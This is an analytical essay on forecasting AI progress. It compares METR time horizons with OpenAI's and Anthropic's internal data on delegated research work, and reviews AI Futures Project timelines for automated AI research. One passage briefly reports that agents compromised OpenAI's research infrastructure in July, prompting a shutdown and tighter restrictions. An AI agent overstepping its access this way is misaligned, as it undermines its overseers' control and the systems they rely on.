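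Naam lists three of the critics' objections in an addendum: the benchmark index may be a poor choice, Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals, and some of the tasks may be impossible. The index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Naam calculates the benchmark horizons by converting ECI scores into METR horizons, so an error in the conversion would change all the ratios.

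We can test this for OpenAI without ECI. METR's 40-hour result for models such as GPT-6 Astra corresponds to about 8 hours at 80 percent success. That is 40 times Naam's 12 minutes for OpenAI and 29 times the 16 minutes from the two bands. Naam's ratio of 33 lies between those two ratios, so it doesn't depend on ECI.

The larger ratios are harder to defend. If the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would mean a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, over three times what METR measured two months later. Anthropic's lead could explain part of the difference between the ratios of 33 and 133, because the ratio of 133 uses the best model from any company. But it can't explain the ratio of 33 itself, which compares OpenAI's internal results with benchmark predictions for matching models.

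Using an 80 percent success rate also makes the gap look larger. At 50 percent, METR's 40 hours is 18 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data, which is 4.2 doublings, or only about 15 months at the latest growth rate. At 80 percent, the ratio is 33, but the delay is still only 18 months.

### Whose hours and which tasks

Some of the gap probably comes from measuring human time differently. METR times people who are new to the code, while OpenAI's estimates may be for researchers who already know it. Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long, and a difference at the upper end of that range would by itself account for the whole gap at 50 percent success.

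METR's chart could then be accurate but still mislead anyone who takes its hours to be the time an AI company's own staff would need. The shorter horizon is the relevant one for a company that wants to know when agents can take over a month of its researchers' work.

Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could also distort the trend in either direction. As agents improve, people tend to give them harder work. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* found that Codex users moved from short interactions towards longer and more difficult tasks as Codex got better at working independently. In May 2026, more than 70 percent of users gave it at least one task that would take a person over an hour. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but a three-hour task in October could still be messier than a three-hour task in March, in which case the success rates would understate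 how much agents have improved.

Researchers may also have learned which tasks agents can do and given them more of those. Suppose agents always complete 79 percent of one kind of task and 25 percent of another. If the easy kind grows from a tenth of all tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 30 to 52 percent, even though the agents haven't improved. That 22-point rise is nearly as large as the one OpenAI reported for each band. One reason to suspect some shift of this kind is that monitoring training runs, at which agents are very successful, was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August.

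Events at OpenAI may also have changed the mix of tasks. On July 20, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Teams had to change how they ran experiments, so some of the work they delegated that autumn may have been unusual.

A changing mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Success rates doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other, and models improved rapidly on fixed sets of tasks over the same period. But OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate changes in what agents can do. A better test would be to give today's agents the tasks that researchers delegated in March, with the code and data as they were then.

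### Tasks that nobody could complete

A success rate also depends on how many of the tasks are possible. Benchmark designers usually check that someone can solve a task, but researchers often ask for things that turn out not to work. An agent might be asked to find a bug that isn't there, or to get an improvement from a bad idea. If the classifier counts all of these as failures, even a perfect agent would score below 100%.

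Suppose a fifth of delegated tasks in both bands are impossible. No agent could then do better than 80 percent at any length. To see how agents do on the possible tasks, we can divide each of OpenAI's success rates by 0.8 and repeat the two-band calculation:

| Horizon on possible tasks | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 hours | 4.1 hours | 4 months |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

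The 80% horizon no longer appears to have stalled. OpenAI's 80% horizon rose very slowly between June and October, but even a modest share of impossible tasks could hold it down while agents improved. The slow rise therefore may not show, as Naam argues, that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

This makes the October 80% horizon 2.7 times as long, which reduces the gap in level from 33-fold to about 12-fold. Impossible tasks could explain the whole gap only if most long tasks were impossible. If agents could do 80% of the possible tasks that take four to eight hours, an overall success rate of 35% would mean that 56% of tasks in that band were impossible. That seems too high for work that a company pays researchers to set up, although nobody outside OpenAI can check.

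Together, however, impossible tasks and the difference in human time could explain the gap. Multiplying a factor of 2.7 by a factor of 5 to 18 gives 13 to 49, and the 33-fold gap is well within that range. The gap can therefore be explained without assuming that METR's measurements are wrong, and there is little room for a large extra penalty from messiness, at least on delegated tasks whose outcomes a classifier can judge.

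Research ideas that don't work also make scoring difficult. An agent that runs a careful experiment and shows that an idea fails has done its job, so counting that as a failure would understate its ability. But an agent that gives up too early can produce the same negative result, as the agents with the unpublished NeurIPS questions did. Telling the two apart takes someone who understands the research. Naam gives METR credit for trying to make its tests more like real work, including in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. They acknowledge in the update's title that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

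### Anthropic's share of work led by Claude

Anthropic has published the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, rather than a success rate. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by how long they take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

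It would be a mistake to compare Anthropic's 26 percent with OpenAI's 46 or 35 percent. OpenAI divides the tasks that agents completed alone by the tasks researchers delegated. Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work, including work that nobody gave to Claude:

share led by Claude = share of work delegated × share of delegated work that Claude leads

Anthropic would get 26 percent if it delegated a third of its work and Claude led about four fifths of that, which would suggest a reliable agent that researchers use cautiously. It would also get 26 percent if it delegated two thirds and Claude led about two fifths of that, which would suggest a much less reliable agent that researchers use for most of their work.

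Supervision makes the comparison even harder. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. This fits the definition of leading a task. OpenAI might not count it as a success without intervention, because its classifier might treat the engineer's approval as an intervention.

The weighting also makes Anthropic's figure sensitive to a few long projects, since one 40-hour task counts as much as 40 one-hour tasks. Claude counts as leading a task only if it completes most of it, so the share can jump when Claude goes from doing slightly less than half of many tasks to slightly more than half.

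The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is strong evidence that Anthropic's staff now hand over much larger pieces of work. But the rise reflects better models, greater trust in them and new ways of working, so we can't calculate a doubling time for the horizon from it. Anthropic would have to publish success rates by task length to make that possible. Naam criticises the company for not releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

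## Forecasts of automated AI research built on time horizons

To predict when AI will automate AI research, forecasters have to decide what time horizon an agent would need to do a researcher's job. Nobody knows how long that horizon is, and small differences in how fast forecasters assume agents will approach it can move the predicted date by decades.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, first based its forecasts on time horizons but now relies more on how much AI speeds up AI developers' own work. In November 2026 its members moved their forecasts to 2027, mainly because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This speed-up is good evidence that agents make researchers faster, but weaker evidence that agents can replace them.

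### From a horizon to an automated coder

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* how superhuman AI could arrive during 2027. At the time, they considered that the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

One of the forecasts behind the scenario extended METR's trend until agents could do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. Another started from the predicted date when agents would master RE-Bench, then added time for factors that such tests leave out, including large codebases, work without outside feedback, several projects at once, specialised knowledge, and the agents' cost and speed.

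The group's later model has a similar first milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon required for this milestone from three years to one. Few coding tasks take a year, so the requirement is partly an allowance for what METR's tasks don't test.

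If the 80% horizon is now about 8 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, agents would meet different requirements on these dates:

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Months from November 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 4.4 | 16 | Spring 2028 |
| One year | 8.0 | 29 | Spring 2029 |
| Three years | 9.6 | 34 | Autumn 2029 |

Cutting the required horizon from three years to one brings the forecast date forward by less than six months. If the doubling time stays constant, even a large error in the required horizon has a modest effect on the date.

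### When each doubling is easier than the last

The AI Futures Project doesn't assume a constant doubling time. Its model has a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets how much harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months and the factor is g, then n doublings take:

D × (1 − g^n) / (1 − g)

When g is 1, every doubling takes equally long and the total is simply D × n. When g is less than 1, each doubling is faster than the last. These are the results for the eight doublings to a one-year horizon, with a first doubling of 3.6 months:

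| Growth factor (g) | Months for eight doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 | Early 2028 |
| 0.9 | 20 | Summer 2028 |
| 1.0 | 29 | Spring 2029 |
| 1.1 | 41 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 59 | Autumn 2031 |

With any factor below 1, the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. At 0.9, that would take 36 months. There is a reasonable argument for an infinite horizon, although it sounds absurd. An AI that could do everything a person can do would have no task length at which it started to fail, so its horizon would be infinite. If such an AI is possible, growth has to become faster than exponential at some point.

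A year of data can hardly distinguish a factor of 1 from a factor of 0.9, because three doublings take 10.8 months with the first and 9.8 months with the second. Yet in METR's January note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa wrote that this one parameter can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. The full model's range is wider than the one in the table partly because it measures difficulty in effective compute rather than months. Effective compute combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms. A hard doubling therefore takes even longer if effective compute grows slowly.

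By August the forecasters themselves had become dissatisfied with the method, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called its weaknesses huge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They didn't know which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would, and people disagreed strongly about how much faster than exponentially horizons would grow.

### Forecasting from uplift

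Their preferred alternative was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to an Automated Coder = doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These imply 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and end in May 2028.

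Uplift is closer than a time horizon to what the forecast predicts, since it concerns real work on private code with all its missing context, but it is hard to measure. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave a geometric mean uplift of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Keeping Kokotajlo's other two numbers, the forecast date is autumn 2027 if current uplift is 4 and spring 2029 if it is 1.2.

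The forecasters also tried company revenue as a third method, and were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters' overall predictions still differed a lot. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80 percent interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

Until then, AI had improved more slowly than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75 percent. The November forecasts are therefore a large change for the group.

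### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The change came from METR's study of AI research and development at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

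The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the 1.9 estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

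A lasting rise in the growth rate matters more for long forecasts than a single jump, and the two are hard to tell apart. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Unreleased models make this argument harder to maintain, and including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of LessWrong comments, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump combined with a smaller rise in the slope, to 1.63 times the old one, also fits well.

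METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Cotra points out that Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for believing that AI is mainly responsible. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That motive is plausible, since competitors would benefit from knowing how to do research faster.

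### A steeper trend on clean tasks

A straight line on the capabilities index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, as dprkay notes, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. On METR's enlarged task suite, the time horizon doubled every 4.3 months for models released since 2023. A 1.9-fold acceleration would cut that to 2.3 months, and the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a month by April 2027, a few months earlier than if it doubled every 3.6 months.

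This only covers tasks like those in the index. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to more complex work. AI help could even widen the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work if Anthropic's researchers use it mainly to build more scored training tasks.

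On the other hand, the work that got faster was real AI research, with unclear goals and expensive experiments, so agents must be useful for at least parts of it. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that a company can speed up research more easily by using AI for selected parts of the work than by automating it from start to finish. On this view, tests of whether agents can do research alone are a poor guide to how much they speed it up. Similarly, Anthropic's faster progress doesn't show that its agents could complete a month-long project.

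### The move to 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's report, forecasts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of the authors now expect this in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Kokotajlo, whose previous forecast was the earliest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

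They infer from METR's report that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Attributing 80 percent of a 0.9 increase in speed to AI gives roughly this figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

They then forecast the date in several ways:

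| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI | Some time in 2027 |
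| Keep only the runs of their own model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing what to investigate and how. Agents were also weakest at this in the tests of open-ended research. The result for Davidson's model assumes that better software alone can keep accelerating progress. The February date becomes later if the runs must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, because that requirement excludes the sharpest recent growth.

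None of the first five methods extrapolates METR's time horizon. The group's own model uses it as only one of three ways to estimate what an Automated Coder requires. The 2027 forecasts therefore avoid many of the problems with horizons, but they depend heavily on data from one company. If Anthropic's staff overrate how much AI helps them, or if METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI, several of the methods would be wrong in the same direction.

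### Can researchers really be ten times as fast?

One way to check whether AI explains the speed-up is to calculate how much faster researchers would have to work. Training compute hasn't accelerated, so Cotra reasons that better algorithms must account for the whole speed-up. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

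But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times faster requires speeding up labor by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that labor would have to speed up about 10 times.

In October, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 12 in informal emoji polls on Slack, which METR treats as very loose evidence. In July, METR (2026) made a more cautious estimate of the uplift if Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code. If coding had taken up half of their time, the uplift would be the square root of eight, or 2.8, under one standard economic model. This estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but it leaves out any help with other work.

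Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had first accepted that AI uplift could explain METR's findings, then found that the necessary uplift had implausible consequences. The argument uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of how software progress depends on labor and computing power:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers seven times as fast, the company would be better off giving up AI only if the alternative were losing more than 91 percent of its research compute or, by a similar calculation, 98 percent of its researchers. The figures from OpenAI's staff survey are much lower, at 30 percent of compute or 40 percent of headcount, and imply that AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast.

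Researchers in the OpenAI survey compared frontier agents with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI. GPT-5.2 was already a useful coding agent, so the full uplift must be larger than 1.3, and the survey can't refute the Anthropic estimate by itself. The two companies may also differ. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 12 is too large to take self-reported multiples at face value.

Faster growth in computing power could also explain some of the acceleration. METR ruled this out for training compute, but not for the compute used in experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to let them run more experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that doubling the trend in experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls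 below half once experimental compute is included.

If that is right, the forecast for 2027 has less support. Agents can work more hours as models get cheaper, but a company can't keep expanding its experiments faster than trend forever. AI help would still be the reason for much of the extra spending on experiments, so how much credit goes to AI help and how much to the spending depends partly on how they are counted.

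Google's Gemini 4 models have caught up with the leaders on benchmarks, although the company reports much less automation of research than METR found at Anthropic. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI uplift isn't yet decisive in the competition between companies. The evidence is weak because Google may have made up for slower research with its very large supply of chips.

### From tasks to jobs

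The forecasts still have to justify the step from automating tasks to automating jobs, which is premise 5 of the argument that extends the trend to research. In 2025, when the best agents had horizons of about an hour, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked why so little hour-long work had been automated. Most emails take much less than an hour to write, yet people still write them.

Ho's reasons include that horizons differ widely between domains and that a 50% chance of success isn't reliable enough for many tasks. To show how misleading a single domain can be, Ho cites Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that computers of the early 1990s would have had a horizon of hours or days at chess, though nobody would have concluded that they could do a day's office work.

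The third reason is that real jobs bundle tasks together. An AI can write a polite reply to a job offer, but it doesn't know whether Ho wants the job or has time for a call. A reply about a project may depend on a conversation that nobody recorded. Giving an AI this context would require recording many more conversations, which would raise privacy problems. Ho also notes that a large job can in principle be split into one-second steps, but an AI that could do each step still couldn't do the job, because someone would have to carry the context from one step to the next.

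Jobs are probably easier to split into separate tasks for agents at an AI company than in most workplaces. Much of the relevant context is already in code, experiment logs and internal messages, and the company has a strong incentive to reorganise its work around agents. But a researcher's reasons for distrusting a dataset, or for dropping an idea a year ago, may not be written down.

METR's tasks don't test this kind of work. In the January note, Kwa points out that every task in the suite is self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace someone on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. We can't tell which from the measurement, because no task involves a conversation with a person.

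One reply is that an agent can't succeed at a month-long task without learning the project's context along the way. Newcomers took up to 18 times as long as maintainers on short fixes, but might take only twice as long on a month's work. The correction would then shrink from 4.2 doublings to one, or from 15 months to less than four. This reply applies to context that an agent can find by reading and experimenting, but not to knowledge it could get only by asking a colleague or to goals that change after a meeting.

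Kwa warned that doubling the horizon needn't double the amount of automation. Suppose a researcher has to step in 20 times during a project, for half an hour each time, which takes 10 hours in total. If a better agent needs help only 10 times, but each problem takes 50 minutes, the researcher still spends more than eight hours helping, only a sixth less than before.

Kwa wrote that estimating a research speed-up from a time horizon would require detailed logs or screen recordings of how people spend their time when they work with agents. Even a task's value may be a poor guide to whether a model can do it. OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, although a higher price should usually mean more hours of work. Kwa said he still didn't know why the two were uncorrelated.

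### Why forecasts range from 2027 to 2040

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is a much broader milestone than a Superhuman AI Researcher, so the two dates don't directly contradict each other, but Erdil's probabilities do conflict with the AI Futures Project's. He gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028.

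The disagreement can't be mainly about the doubling time. Even if the horizon on METR's tasks went back to doubling every seven months, it would double more than 22 times by 2040 and exceed 80,000 working years. Anyone whose median forecast is 2040 must expect either that growth will stop long before then or that AI agents with a very long horizon on such tasks could still be unable to do most jobs.

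People who expect a long wait usually argue for the second, according to Tadepalli. They think an AI that excels at AI research would still lack data on how other work is done, and that collecting that data in the outside world takes time. METR's report doesn't address this, because it covers only progress towards automating AI research. Someone could accept all of its findings and still expect full automation in 2040.

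Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, takes the opposite view. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. After watching AI improve in fields where its answers can be checked, he now expects it to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasoning relies on premise 5 twice, first to get from checkable problems to AI research and then from AI research to everything else. The AI Futures Project has direct evidence for part of the first step from the speed-up at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project and Erdil disagree most about the second step.
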